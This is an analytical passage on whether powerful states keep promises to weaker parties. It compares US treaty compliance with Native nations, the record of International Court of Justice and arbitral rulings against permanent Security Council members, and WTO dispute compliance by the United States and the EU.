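The Sioux case weakened this rule but did not overturn it. In 1980 the Supreme Court declined to presume good faith and looked at the evidence, including the Claims Commission's finding that Congress had made no effort to pay the full value of the Black Hills. It ruled that the United States had taken the land and owed compensation under the Constitution. This constitutional basis greatly increased the award because it entitled the Sioux to interest from 1877. They received $17.1 million plus about $88 million in interest (5 percent simple interest for 103 years), for a total of around $105 million, compared with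 about $17.5 million for an ordinary claim before the Commission.

The Sioux refused the money because they want the land. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the unclaimed sum, with interest, at more than $2 billion. The court could order payment but did not return the hills. A weaker party can win damages a century later and still not get what its treaty promised.

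In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in eastern Oklahoma still existed. The United States had promised that land to the Creeks in the 1830s, when it forced them out of the Southeast. Congress later divided the land, and Oklahoma governed it as an ordinary part of the state for more than a century. The Court ruled five to four that the reservation still existed, because only clear language from Congress could end it, and long neglect of the treaty was not enough. Oklahoma had therefore lacked the power to prosecute Native defendants for serious crimes there.

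The Navajo Nation lost 5–4 in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023). Its 1868 treaty set aside a reservation in the dry Southwest, and everyone agreed that this included a right to the water the reservation needed. The Navajo wanted a court to make the federal government assess their needs and plan how to meet them. The majority ruled that the treaty did not require the government to do so. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had written the *McGirt* opinion, dissented, arguing that the Navajo were asking only that the United States identify the water it held for them. As in defense pacts, narrow wording makes a treaty easier to keep, and on the majority's reading the United States has complied with this one even though many Navajo homes have no running water.

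State courts have since limited *McGirt*. In July 2025 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation still had to pay state income tax, because it read *McGirt* as covering only criminal jurisdiction. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an Apache group's suit to stop the transfer of Oak Flat, a sacred site in Arizona, to a copper mining company. The suit rested mainly on religious freedom but also invoked an 1852 treaty.

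### Was every treaty broken?

Bunk's *Ely Parker's Ambivalent Legacy*, an essay on the end of treaty-making, reports almost universal agreement that the United States violated its treaties with Native nations. People often make the stronger claim that it broke every one of them. Whether that is true depends on what counts as breaking a treaty.

If one unkept promise is enough to break a treaty, the claim that the United States broke every treaty may be nearly right, but readers would learn little from it about how often the government kept its promises. Suppose, hypothetically, that each treaty contained 13 promises and the United States had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping each one. About a quarter of the treaties (0.9¹³) would have no breach, and three quarters would count as broken. The claim is false if it means that the United States kept none of its promises.

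In the 1794 treaty with the Six Nations at Canandaigua, New York, the United States agreed to spend $4,500 a year on goods for them. It still sends cloth every year, but the sum has never risen with prices. The United States also promised the Seneca, one of the six, that it would never claim their land or disturb their use of it. In the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of the Seneca reservation. The government kept the promise that required little of it. Similarly, after the treaty at Fort Laramie, the army gave up three remote forts but not the gold fields.

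These examples suggest that whether the United States kept a treaty depended more on how tempted it was to break it than on how solemnly it had promised. But these are well-known cases, and most of them are well known because something went wrong. Nobody has tested the pattern on a random sample of the treaties.

Courts have enforced other treaty promises more fully. In 1854 and 1855 several nations in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" other citizens. The state restricted their fishing for decades before the federal government sued it on their behalf. In 1974 Judge George Boldt ruled that the nations could take up to half the harvestable salmon, and the Supreme Court largely upheld him in 1979. In 2018 the justices divided evenly in a later stage of the case, leaving in place an order that the state replace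 road culverts that kept salmon from swimming upstream.

Courts have upheld some treaty rights that officials had treated as extinct. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld hunting and fishing rights that the Mille Lacs Chippewa of Minnesota had kept in an 1837 treaty. In 2019 it ruled that Wyoming's statehood had not ended the Crow right to hunt on unoccupied federal land. Both votes were five to four. Courts also still enforce parts of the 1868 Sioux treaty. In 2009 a federal court awarded damages under it to an Oglala woman whom an army recruiter had assaulted, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that the government still owes the Rosebud Sioux competent medical care led by physicians.

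In most of these cases the opponent was a state and the dispute was over fish, game or jurisdiction, so the federal government did not have to give up much to enforce the treaty. The nations also waited a long time for enforcement, and the fishing treaties were nearly 120 years old when Boldt ruled. Those promises would have counted as broken in a compliance rate calculated in 1970 but could have counted as kept in one calculated in 1980. The gains came from the courts of the stronger party, and a different majority could narrow them.

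Some treaty promises depend on action by the political branches. The Treaty of New Echota gave the Cherokee the right to a delegate in the House of Representatives once Congress provided for one. The Cherokee Nation named a delegate in 2019, but the House had not seated her by the end of 2025.

The right to half the salmon is also worth little if few salmon return. Dams in the Columbia River basin have reduced the runs that four nations with 1855 treaties depend on. In December 2023 the federal government promised those nations, along with Oregon and Washington, money and studies to restore the fish, and the parties put their lawsuit over the dams on hold. In June 2025 President Trump withdrew from the agreement. The treaties remained in force, and the lawsuit resumed that autumn.

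## International court rulings against powerful states

Native nations usually had to bring their claims in the courts of the country that had broken its promises. A foreign state can sometimes take a stronger state to an international court, where neither government controls the judges. But such a court can hear a case only if both states have agreed to its authority, and it has no police to enforce an adverse ruling (a judgment or award against a state).

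### How a weaker state gets a ruling

Two states in a dispute can sign a special agreement to submit it to the International Court of Justice. States can also consent in advance, either by joining a treaty that sends disputes about its meaning to the court or by filing a declaration that accepts cases from any state that has done the same. Lawyers call advance consent "compulsory jurisdiction", though no state has to give it.

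By 2005 only 66 of 191 states had filed a declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, most of them with strong reservations, according to Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*. Britain had one in force, but the other four permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China and France) did not. Britain's declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, an association made up largely of its former colonies. Mauritius, a member, therefore could not use it to sue Britain over the Chagos Islands.

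A weaker state that can't rely on a declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction has to find a treaty that both sides have joined and fit its complaint to that treaty. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine relied on the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and had no right to attack on that pretext. In March the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case went on. In February 2024 it ruled that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the invasion had violated the convention, so the case can't end in a judgment against the invasion.

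The Philippines had a similar difficulty with China because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea provides for compulsory arbitration, but not over who owns an island. The Philippines instead asked the arbitrators what rights at sea China could claim around the disputed reefs and rocks.

A powerful state can also withdraw its consent to a court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua sued the United States on April 9, 1984, over the mining of its harbors and American support for the Contra rebels. Three days earlier, Washington had announced that it no longer accepted cases about Central America. The court held that the announcement came too late, because the American declaration of 1946 had promised six months' notice. The United States then stopped taking part in the case, and in October 1985 it ended its declaration altogether.

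After losing a case to Mexico in 2004, the United States left the protocol that had given the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over it. Llamzon expects powerful states to keep obeying rulings where the court's authority is beyond question, and then to narrow that authority. Such a withdrawal, like the end of the Taiwan treaty, can be lawful and still leave weaker states worse off.

### Who can enforce a ruling

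Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, every member promises to comply with the court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If the loser does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" recommend or decide on measures. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) points out that the Council has never used this power. Each permanent member can veto a resolution against itself. When Nicaragua asked the Council in October 1986 to call for compliance with its judgment against the United States, eleven members voted in favor, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

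The possibility of Security Council action can influence a state that has no veto. In 1992 the International Court of Justice divided disputed border land between El Salvador and Honduras. In 2002 Honduras formally complained to the Council that El Salvador was delaying the marking of the border. Llamzon thinks the threat of Council action made El Salvador more willing to negotiate. A similar complaint about a permanent member would have had much less effect.

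An award is more secure when the money to pay it has been set aside beforehand. In 1981 the United States and Iran created a tribunal to settle claims left over from the Iranian revolution, and part of Iran's frozen assets went into an account that paid successful American claimants. By 2004 Americans had won more than $2 billion and Iranians about $1 billion, and the parties had generally complied in full. But only the American side had such an account, because the United States had been able to freeze Iran's assets.

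Garay and colleagues propose that states treat obeying the court's rulings as a duty owed to every state. If a state ignored a ruling, any government could then take countermeasures by suspending an obligation it owes that state. This would give the state that won the case more allies, but small countries' countermeasures would barely affect the United States or China. In trade disputes, by contrast, the World Trade Organization can authorize the winner itself to retaliate.

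### Why published compliance rates differ

Constanze Schulte's 2004 book examined compliance with the International Court of Justice's decisions from the court's founding to the end of 2003. Paulson's *Compliance with final judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987* (2004) covered only the years from 1987 on, as did a later study by Llamzon. Ginsburg and McAdams's *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004) classified cases from the court's whole docket, and Eric Posner and John Yoo used that data in 2005 to compare the different forms of consent to the court's jurisdiction.

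| Study | Judgments covered | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 27 cases that called for action, 1946–2003 | Carrying out the judgment, whatever the motive | "Generally satisfactory", with no percentage |
| Paulson | Final judgments, 1987–2003 | Accepting the judgment and performing it reasonably and in good faith | Most fully obeyed, five less so, none openly defied |
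| Ginsburg and McAdams | Cases with a verdict, 1946–2003 | Carrying out the judgment within a year | 25 of 39, or 64% |
| Posner and Yoo | The same 39 cases | The same | 86% under special agreements, 60% under treaty clauses, 40% under declarations |
| Llamzon | Final judgments after Nicaragua's, to 2007 | As for Paulson, even if it takes years | Almost all substantially obeyed |

The percentages by form of consent are based on few cases (12 of 14, 9 of 15 and 4 of 10). Another 53 disputes had no verdict on compliance. Posner and Yoo gave the overall rate as 61.9 percent, which is the plain average of the three percentages and so gives the group of ten cases as much weight as the group of fifteen. Pooling the cases gives 64 percent.

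Much of the disagreement over compliance comes from how long scholars wait before classifying a case. In October 2002 the court awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, an oil-rich area that Nigeria held. Ginsburg and McAdams counted the case as noncompliance. Nigeria agreed in June 2006 to leave and began its handover that August, so Llamzon counted it as compliance. Reclassifying the case would raise the compliance rate for declarations from 40 to 50 percent.

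Llamzon also objects that Ginsburg and McAdams did not describe what happened after each judgment they classed as disobeyed. His own method can err in the other direction, because he could count a judgment as a success even if the state took a decade to obey it, by which time it may have done the winner little good.

Llamzon lists six disputes in which a state openly refused, at least for a time, to honor a ruling. Two of them ended without a final judgment that ordered anything. If the other four are among the 27 judgments Schulte studied, states at first openly defied roughly 15 percent of those judgments. Shigeru Oda, who served as a judge on the court, was more pessimistic. He counted 13 judgments up to 1999 in cases where the defending state had unsuccessfully objected to jurisdiction, and thought only seven of them (54 percent) had achieved a meaningful result. Four others had lost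 their purpose almost at once, for example because the law of the sea had changed. Without those four, the rate is 7 of 9, or 78 percent.

Oda argued that a state brought to court against its will is less likely to obey the judgment. Ginsburg and McAdams found some support for this, since compliance was least likely after the court had overruled a state's objections. Llamzon disagreed because three of the five doubtful cases he examined had come to the court by special agreement. But he chose those five because compliance was in doubt, and measuring how often each form of consent leads to compliance would also require counting the judgments where it was not.

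The starting date matters even more for weaker states. Paulson, Llamzon and Jones (2014), whose *Why Comply* studies the court's judgments by type of dispute, all began after the judgment for Nicaragua, so they leave out the best-known case of a permanent member defying the court. Their cases come mostly from disputes between smaller countries, many of them over borders. Mitchell and Hensel's *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (2007) lists disputes of these three types submitted to the court and its predecessor up to May 2007. They found a single case of noncompliance, according to *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty Why Comply* (2018). The same article cites the legal scholar Yuval Shany's warning that states may bring only their easy cases, which is another selection effect.

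Compliance records for older arbitrations have large gaps. A.M. Stuyt's survey lists 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 and reports on compliance in 220. States complied in 206 of these, or 94 percent. If states failed to comply in all the unreported cases, the overall rate would be 44 percent.

### Regional powers that gave up territory

In two of Llamzon's cases, a strong neighbor gave up land. Libya had occupied the Aouzou Strip, about 114,000 square kilometers of northern Chad, since 1973. It lost heavily in a war with Chad in 1986 and 1987, and in 1989 the two countries agreed that if talks failed, a court would decide. In February 1994 the court awarded the whole strip to Chad. Libya at first rejected the ruling and reportedly sent more troops, but its last forces left on May 30, monitored by United Nations observers. Llamzon doubts that Libya fully complied in good faith because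 of later reports that it supported rebels in the area.

Nigeria had about eight times Cameroon's population and strong domestic reasons to keep the Bakassi peninsula. Its president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said that what was legally right might not be politically expedient. Britain, France and the United States pressed Nigeria to comply, and Kofi Annan, the United Nations secretary-general, mediated. Nigeria completed the handover in August 2008, almost six years after the judgment. Llamzon suggests that a court can help a government in this position by letting it blame foreign judges for a loss it could not have conceded in negotiations.

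The Libya and Nigeria cases suggest that a stronger state will sometimes give up something important to a weaker one because a court tells it to. But Libya had already failed to win by force, and Nigeria could not veto Security Council action.

### Temporary orders

The court can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it reaches a final judgment. Garay and colleagues, drawing on court reports and an analysis by Matei Alexianu, count ten such measures in the court's first fifty years and eight in the year to July 2024. They judge that states have largely ignored the recent orders against Myanmar, Russia and Israel, and that Azerbaijan disobeyed several, if not all, of the orders Armenia won.

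Four orders against the United States concerned the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. American police had often failed to do so. In 1998 the court asked the United States to delay the execution of Angel Breard, a Paraguayan, and in 1999 that of Walter LaGrand, a German. Virginia executed Breard and Arizona executed LaGrand. In 2001 the court declared for the first time that its provisional measures are binding. In 2003 it ordered the United States not to execute certain Mexican prisoners, and none of them died before the final judgment. But in August 2008 Texas executed another Mexican, José Medellín, despite a new order.

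The United States obeyed one of the four orders. The 2001 ruling may have contributed to the change between 1999 and 2003, although Llamzon allows that other factors may explain it. A binding order still did not prevent the 2008 execution, which was a state government's decision.

### Eight disputes with permanent members

The table below lists well-known disputes in which a state that is not a permanent member of the UN Security Council has obtained a ruling against one that is since the start of 1986. The rulings came from the International Court of Justice or a tribunal under the law of the sea convention, and each called for some change in conduct. Rulings in the same dispute share a row. The list is not complete. For example, it omits the LaGrand case, which raised the same issue as Mexico's, and a 2023 judgment that the United States owes Iran compensation over seized assets.

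| Dispute | What the ruling required | What the permanent member did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States (1986) | End the use of force and support for the Contras; pay reparations | Continued military aid to the Contras until 1988; paid no reparations | Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 |
| Avena, Mexico v. United States (2004) | Review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners | The president told state courts to comply; Oklahoma spared one man; Texas executed several without the required review | Never completed |
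| Philippines v. China (2016) | Respect Philippine rights at sea | Rejected the award; kept its base on Mischief Reef; for a time let Filipinos fish near Scarborough Shoal | Never completed |
| Arctic Sunrise, Netherlands v. Russia (2013–17) | Free a Greenpeace ship and 30 people; pay €5.4 million | Let the people leave in December 2013 and the ship in 2014; paid €2.7 million | Nearly two years from the money award to the settlement |
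| Chagos Islands, Mauritius and Britain (2015, 2019) | Respect Mauritian rights in declaring a marine reserve; an advisory opinion urged Britain to leave | Signed a treaty in 2025 to hand over sovereignty | Six years from the opinion to signature |
| Ukraine v. Russia, Crimea (2017) | Lift the ban on the Crimean Tatars' representative body | Kept the ban | Never completed |
| Ukraine v. Russia, naval vessels (2019) | Immediately release three ships and 24 sailors | Released the sailors in a prisoner exchange, then the ships | About six months |
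| Ukraine v. Russia, invasion (2022) | Suspend military operations | Continued the war | Never completed |

Only one of the eight rulings in the table, over the naval vessels, led the permanent member to do everything required, and it did so late. That is a compliance rate of 13 percent. Three other rulings led to partial compliance or a later settlement, and counting those as successes raises the rate to 50 percent. Both figures are lower than the rates for the court as a whole, but they probably understate how often permanent members obey, because a dispute is more likely to become well known if the loser resists.

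The United States also did not act as a single body in Mexico's case. In February 2005 President George W. Bush said the country would meet its obligation and told state courts to give effect to the judgment. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Llamzon, writing a year earlier, had expected substantial compliance. That optimism could be reasonable in a study that ended in 2007, just as a study that ended in 2004 could be too pessimistic about Nigeria.

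### Staying away, disobeying and settling late

A state that refuses to appear in court has not yet disobeyed a ruling. The International Court of Justice and the law of the sea tribunals may decide a case without an absent party if they are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. An absent state gives up the chance to argue the facts but can more easily call the proceedings illegitimate afterward.

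The United States stayed away from the later part of Nicaragua's case, and China refused to take part in the Philippine arbitration. Russia stayed away from the Arctic Sunrise case and from the hearings on the Ukrainian naval vessels and on its invasion of Ukraine, although it took part in later stages of the invasion case. It still released the Dutch ship and the Ukrainian sailors. In the Crimea case, Russia defended itself fully but disobeyed the order on the Crimean Tatars' representative body, as the court found in 2024. In these few cases, whether a state took part was a poor guide to whether it complied.

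Settling late also differs from refusing, but the winner usually gets less than the ruling entitled it to. The Netherlands accepted half of what the arbitrators had awarded. Nicaragua gave up its claim after an election brought in a government on better terms with Washington. Weak states delay too. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for damage to two warships from mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania agreed to a settlement only in 1992, after its communist government had fallen, and the sum was $2 million, less than the award's 1949 value even without interest. Britain had some leverage in the meantime because it was withholding Albanian gold recovered from the Nazis.

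### The Chagos Islands

Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. It later removed the inhabitants to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In 2010 Britain declared a marine reserve around the islands. Mauritius challenged the reserve under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 2015 arbitrators ruled that Britain had not given proper regard to Mauritian rights, including rights to fish and to the eventual return of the islands. They declined to decide which country had sovereignty over the islands.

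Mauritius persuaded the United Nations General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which did not require Britain's consent. In February 2019 the court advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius and should end its administration of them as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly gave Britain six months to leave. Britain kept control of the islands and replied that the opinion was not binding, which was legally correct.

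Britain opened talks with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands in November 2022, and the two governments signed a treaty in May 2025. Mauritius would gain sovereignty over all the islands, while Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years and pay an average of about £101 million a year. The American government welcomed the agreement at first, but in January 2026 President Trump called it an act of "great stupidity", and the British government postponed the bill it needed for ratification. In early 2026 the treaty had not taken effect, and Britain still administered the islands.

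The opinion probably helped Mauritius by making other countries less willing to accept Britain's title and putting the base's long-term legal position in doubt. The treaty still protects the stronger states' main interest, because the base would remain. A third state delayed the treaty, though it was not a party to it or to the court proceedings.

### Allison's claim

Just before the July 2016 ruling against China, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison predicted that Beijing would ignore it, as other great powers had ignored such rulings. He argued that no permanent member of the UN Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or national security.

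Taken literally, the claim fits the table. No row shows a permanent member accepting a court's authority to limit its sovereignty or security and then carrying out the whole ruling. Russia returned the Ukrainian sailors and ships, but it still denied the tribunal's jurisdiction and presented the sailors' return as part of an exchange. In Mexico's case, the American president accepted the duty to comply, but reviewing criminal sentences hardly affected national security.

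In half of the cases in the table, the permanent member at least partly complied, contrary to the looser claim that permanent members simply ignore rulings. Russia's payment to the Netherlands, its release of the naval vessels and Britain's treaty with Mauritius all came after Allison wrote. These cases show that a government may reject a ruling and still do some of what it requires, especially when a settlement lets it avoid conceding the legal point.

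Allison's phrase "in their view" also makes the claim hard to disprove, because whenever a permanent member obeys, one can say that it did not think its vital interests were at stake. In 1984, for example, a chamber of the International Court of Justice drew the maritime boundary between Canada and the United States in the Gulf of Maine. The United States accepted the line, which gave Canada part of Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground that both countries had claimed. The boundary concerned sovereign rights at sea, but the United States had agreed beforehand to let the court draw it and received most of the disputed area.

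The table cannot separate the effect of power from that of the veto, because all five permanent members have both. Nigeria was much stronger than Cameroon but had no veto, and it gave up Bakassi under pressure from stronger countries. In 2002 the British High Commission in Nigeria told the government that the court's judgments were binding and that it had to comply. Few governments can press Britain, China, Russia or the United States in the same way.

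## Trade rulings against the United States and the European Union

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main agreements on world trade, gave weaker states two advantages that they lack at the International Court of Justice. No member could refuse to be sued, and a winner could raise tariffs against a loser that would not comply. The European Union (EU) is a WTO member in its own right and is responsible for its member states' trade policy. From 1995 until late 2019, when the dispute system partly broke down, other governments won dozens of rulings against the EU and the United States.

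### From complaint to retaliation

A government that thinks another WTO member has broken the rules first asks for talks. If the talks fail, the case can go through five further steps. Most of the figures for how long these steps take in practice come from *Implementation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Davey, 2005). Davey directed the WTO's legal division in the 1990s.

| Step | What happens | Time under the rules | Time in practice |
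|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Three experts hear both sides and issue a report | 9 months | 12 to 13 months on average |
| Appeal | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members review points of law | 60 to 90 days | Nearly always within 90 days up to 2004 |
| Reasonable period to comply | The loser changes the offending policy | 15 months at most, as a guideline | Usually 8 to 9 months |
| Compliance review | A panel decides whether the change is enough | 90 days | Often months longer |
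| Retaliation | The winner suspends trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs, up to a limit that arbitrators can set | The winner asks within 30 days of the missed deadline | Four cases by early 2009 |

A World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute report took effect unless every member, including the winner, opposed it. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), any government could block a report, even the one that had lost.

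Retaliation makes up only for current losses. If an illegal tariff costs a country $50 million in exports a year and the case takes five years, the winner gets nothing for the $250 million already lost. Losers therefore have a reason to delay. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, examined 36 reports by compliance panels. Only three found full compliance, and 21 of the other 33 led to requests to retaliate. He concluded that these losers had mostly understood the rulings but were unwilling, or politically unable, to carry them out.

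Lawyers disagree about whether a government may accept retaliation instead of changing its policy. The trade lawyer Judith Bello argued in 1996 that WTO rules are not binding in the traditional sense, because the organization has no jail and cannot award damages. John Jackson replied in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports* (2004) that a losing state has a duty to comply. Scholars who measure compliance generally follow Jackson and count a losing state that accepts retaliation as noncompliant.

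### Why the WTO gives a better count

Brewster and Chilton point out in *Supplying Compliance* (2014) that the WTO's compulsory jurisdiction makes it harder for states to keep sensitive disputes away from the judges than it is at most international courts. It also means a panel decides whether a breach occurred, so scholars don't have to choose between two governments' readings of a treaty. The system has also handled enough cases to allow statistical comparison.

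Governments settle many disputes before anyone files a complaint, so the cases that reach a panel are harder than average. Other disputes may go unfiled because small states lack the lawyers to sue or fear angering a large trading partner. In *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints* (2005), Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons tested whether that fear affects which members governments sue. They found that poorer complainants tended to sue members with large markets, which suggests that a government that can afford only a few cases picks those with the most trade at stake.

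Kucik's *The Crisis in Geneva* counts 154 WTO complaints against the United States in 25 years, more than against the EU and China combined. The United States lost 89 percent of its disputes, close to the 92 percent average for all members. Complainants evidently bring cases they expect to win, so the WTO's compliance rates mostly describe what governments do after a fairly clear breach.

### How often the losers comply

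Davey (2009), in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, reported that losing parties complied with 83 percent of rulings in the system's first ten years. Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal division, also judged the record good in *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (2007). Reich used a simpler test for 1995 to 2015, counting a losing party as complying unless the winner asked for permission to retaliate. Brewster and Chilton studied only the United States, using a list of unresolved cases kept by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

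| Study | Cases | What counts as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davey | Rulings due in the first ten years, about 60 | Carrying out the ruling, even late | 83% |
| Davey | The same | Carrying it out on time | About 60% |
| Reich | 141 disputes with at least one violation | No request to retaliate | 81% |
| Reich | 75 winners against the United States | The same | 65% |
| Reich | 52 winners against developing countries | The same | 98% |
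| Brewster and Chilton | 37 disputes the United States lost | Not on the list of unresolved cases in 2012 | 65% |

The rate of about 80 percent hides a large gap between strong and weak members. Reich's totals imply that another 65 complainants won cases against rich members other than the United States, mainly the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia. They asked to retaliate 11 times, including six against the EU, which gives a compliance rate of 83 percent. Davey found a similar gap in punctuality, with the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia complying on time in half their cases and developing countries in more than 80 percent.

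Part of the American shortfall comes from one law, the Byrd Amendment, which paid the proceeds of certain import duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties. Eleven members won the case against it, and the law accounted for eight of the 26 requests to retaliate against the United States. Counting that case as a single victory and leaving out two repeat requests by Brazil and Japan in the same dispute raises the American rate from 65 to about 74 percent, which is still the lowest of the three groups.

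Reich's test can also overstate compliance. In 2002 the EU won a case against an American law that denies protection to some trademarks connected with property that Cuba confiscated. Two decades later Congress had not changed the law to comply with the ruling, but the EU never asked to retaliate, so by Reich's test the United States complied.

Even timely compliance may achieve little. Davey found that the United States carried out 12 of the 23 rulings due by the end of 2004 without significant delay. Seven of the 12 concerned safeguards, which are temporary barriers against a surge of imports, and in four of these the government let the barrier expire. Those cases had taken so long that the domestic industries got most of the protection they had wanted.

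### When Congress has to act

Brewster and Chilton started with 113 complaints filed against the United States before 2012. They merged duplicates and removed cases the country had won, settled or was still fighting, which left 37. The government had resolved 24 of them, on average 1,022 days after the complaint.

They then asked which features of a case predicted the other 13. Only the need for a vote in Congress stood out statistically. When compliance required one, the United States was 42 to 63 percentage points more likely not to comply, depending on the other factors in the model. For example, President George W. Bush could end illegal steel tariffs by order in 2003, soon after losing on appeal. Complying with a 2000 ruling against a tax break for exporters required legislation, and Congress repealed the tax break only in 2004. Brewster and Chilton attribute the difference to the many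 hurdles a bill must clear and to Congress's weaker interest in good relations abroad.

Only seven cases needed Congress, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but Davey's reading of the individual cases supports the view that there is one. He found that the Clinton and Bush administrations carried out rulings more or less on time whenever they could do so by administrative action.

Other countries have similar obstacles. Peritz's *Book and WTO Dispute Data* describes a database of whether, when and how losing governments complied. Her 2020 article inferred compliance from changes in trade between the two sides of a dispute. It found that governments complied less when they had more veto players, meaning people or bodies whose consent is needed to change policy. A weaker state may therefore persuade a foreign president and still get nothing, as Mexico did when Texas refused to review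 the cases of Mexican prisoners.

### Whether the winner's size matters

Brewster and Chilton found no evidence that the United States complied more readily when the complainant was larger. The other country's population, its income per person and the value of American exports to it had no statistically significant effect. The United States took longer to comply when a military ally had sued it. They suggest that pressure from abroad may be about the same in every case, so it could raise compliance overall without explaining why compliance varied between cases.

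Chad Bown reached a different result in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2004), a study of disputes from 1973 to 1998. He measured success by whether the losing country imported more of the disputed goods, and found that it did so more when it depended on the complainant as an export market. Both results can hold, because Bown compared many losing countries, some of which depended heavily on the winner, while few countries can do much damage to the United States. A model with 37 cases could also easily miss a moderate effect.

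The EU is one of the few trading partners that can retaliate effectively against the United States. When it threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods over the steel case, President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within weeks. Davey thinks the threat played a major role. Retaliation against the EU worked less well. The United States and Canada won a case against the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and from 1999 they imposed tariffs on European goods. Nearly nine years later the EU had not changed its policy. In 2009 it settled with the United States by opening a quota for beef from untreated cattle, but it kept the ban.

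### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American laws shut its online betting companies out of the United States. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that a government may restrict gambling to protect public morals. But it found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally, because American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The United States changed nothing, and a compliance panel ruled against it in March 2007.

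Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million, which was more than 1 percent of Antigua's economy but less than the United States produced in a minute. Tariffs would have been nearly useless, because Antigua buys too little from American exporters to hurt them and its own consumers would have paid more. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the same value. The WTO formally authorized this in January 2013, but Antigua has never used the right.

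Meanwhile, the United States moved to withdraw the commitment it had broken. The WTO's agreement on services lets a member do this if it compensates the others. By the end of 2007 the United States had agreed on compensation with the EU, Japan and Canada, larger partners that had not brought the case, but not with Antigua, which had won the ruling.

### Brazil and cotton

Brazil complained in 2002 about American subsidies to cotton growers and exporters, which it said lowered world prices. It won in 2005. Congress repealed one program the next year, but a compliance panel and the Appellate Body found in 2007 and 2008 that the remaining subsidies still broke the rules.

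In 2009 the arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by $147.3 million a year over price supports, plus an amount that varied with American export credits. For 2010 the total came to about $829 million. Brazil published a list of American goods on which it would raise tariffs and prepared to suspend some patents and copyrights, which worried American companies outside the cotton industry.

In April 2010, days before the tariffs were due to start, the two governments agreed that the United States would pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers while it reconsidered its subsidies. It stopped paying in the autumn of 2013. A year later it paid a final $300 million, and Brazil dropped the case and agreed not to challenge American cotton support under the farm law then in force. The payments totaled nearly $800 million.

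Brazil got money and some changes in policy, but not the full removal of the subsidies. On Bello's view, the payment was a fair alternative to compliance, while on Jackson's, the United States had paid to keep breaking a rule. Antigua's case would count as a failure on either view. The two cases also show why a compliance rate can miss the effect of a country's size, since Brewster and Chilton count both simply as noncompliance.

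### Appeals to a body with no judges

The United States had long complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, and it began to veto the appointment of new members. *Legalization and Compliance* recounts that by December 11, 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. Parties can still appeal, however, and a panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. The losing party can therefore block a ruling indefinitely by appealing, which lawyers call "appealing into the void".

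In October 2020 the United States appealed a World Trade Organization panel ruling against its tariffs on Chinese goods. The ruling could not take effect while the appeal was pending, and the WTO's Appellate Body had lacked enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019. In December 2022 panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey over American tariffs on steel and aluminum. The US government said it would not remove the tariffs because of the rulings, and it appealed in January 2023. Other members, including India and Indonesia, have also blocked rulings this way, as the EU did in 2020 with a ruling that Russia had won.

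In April 2020 the EU and some other members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators, whose awards bind both sides. China, Brazil, Canada, Japan and, since 2025, Britain belong to it, but the United States and India do not. Its arbitrators decided their first appeal in December 2022, largely for the EU, which had challenged Colombia's duties on frozen fries. In 2024 the EU asked for a compliance panel because it thought Colombia's changes were insufficient. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU in a patent dispute with China.

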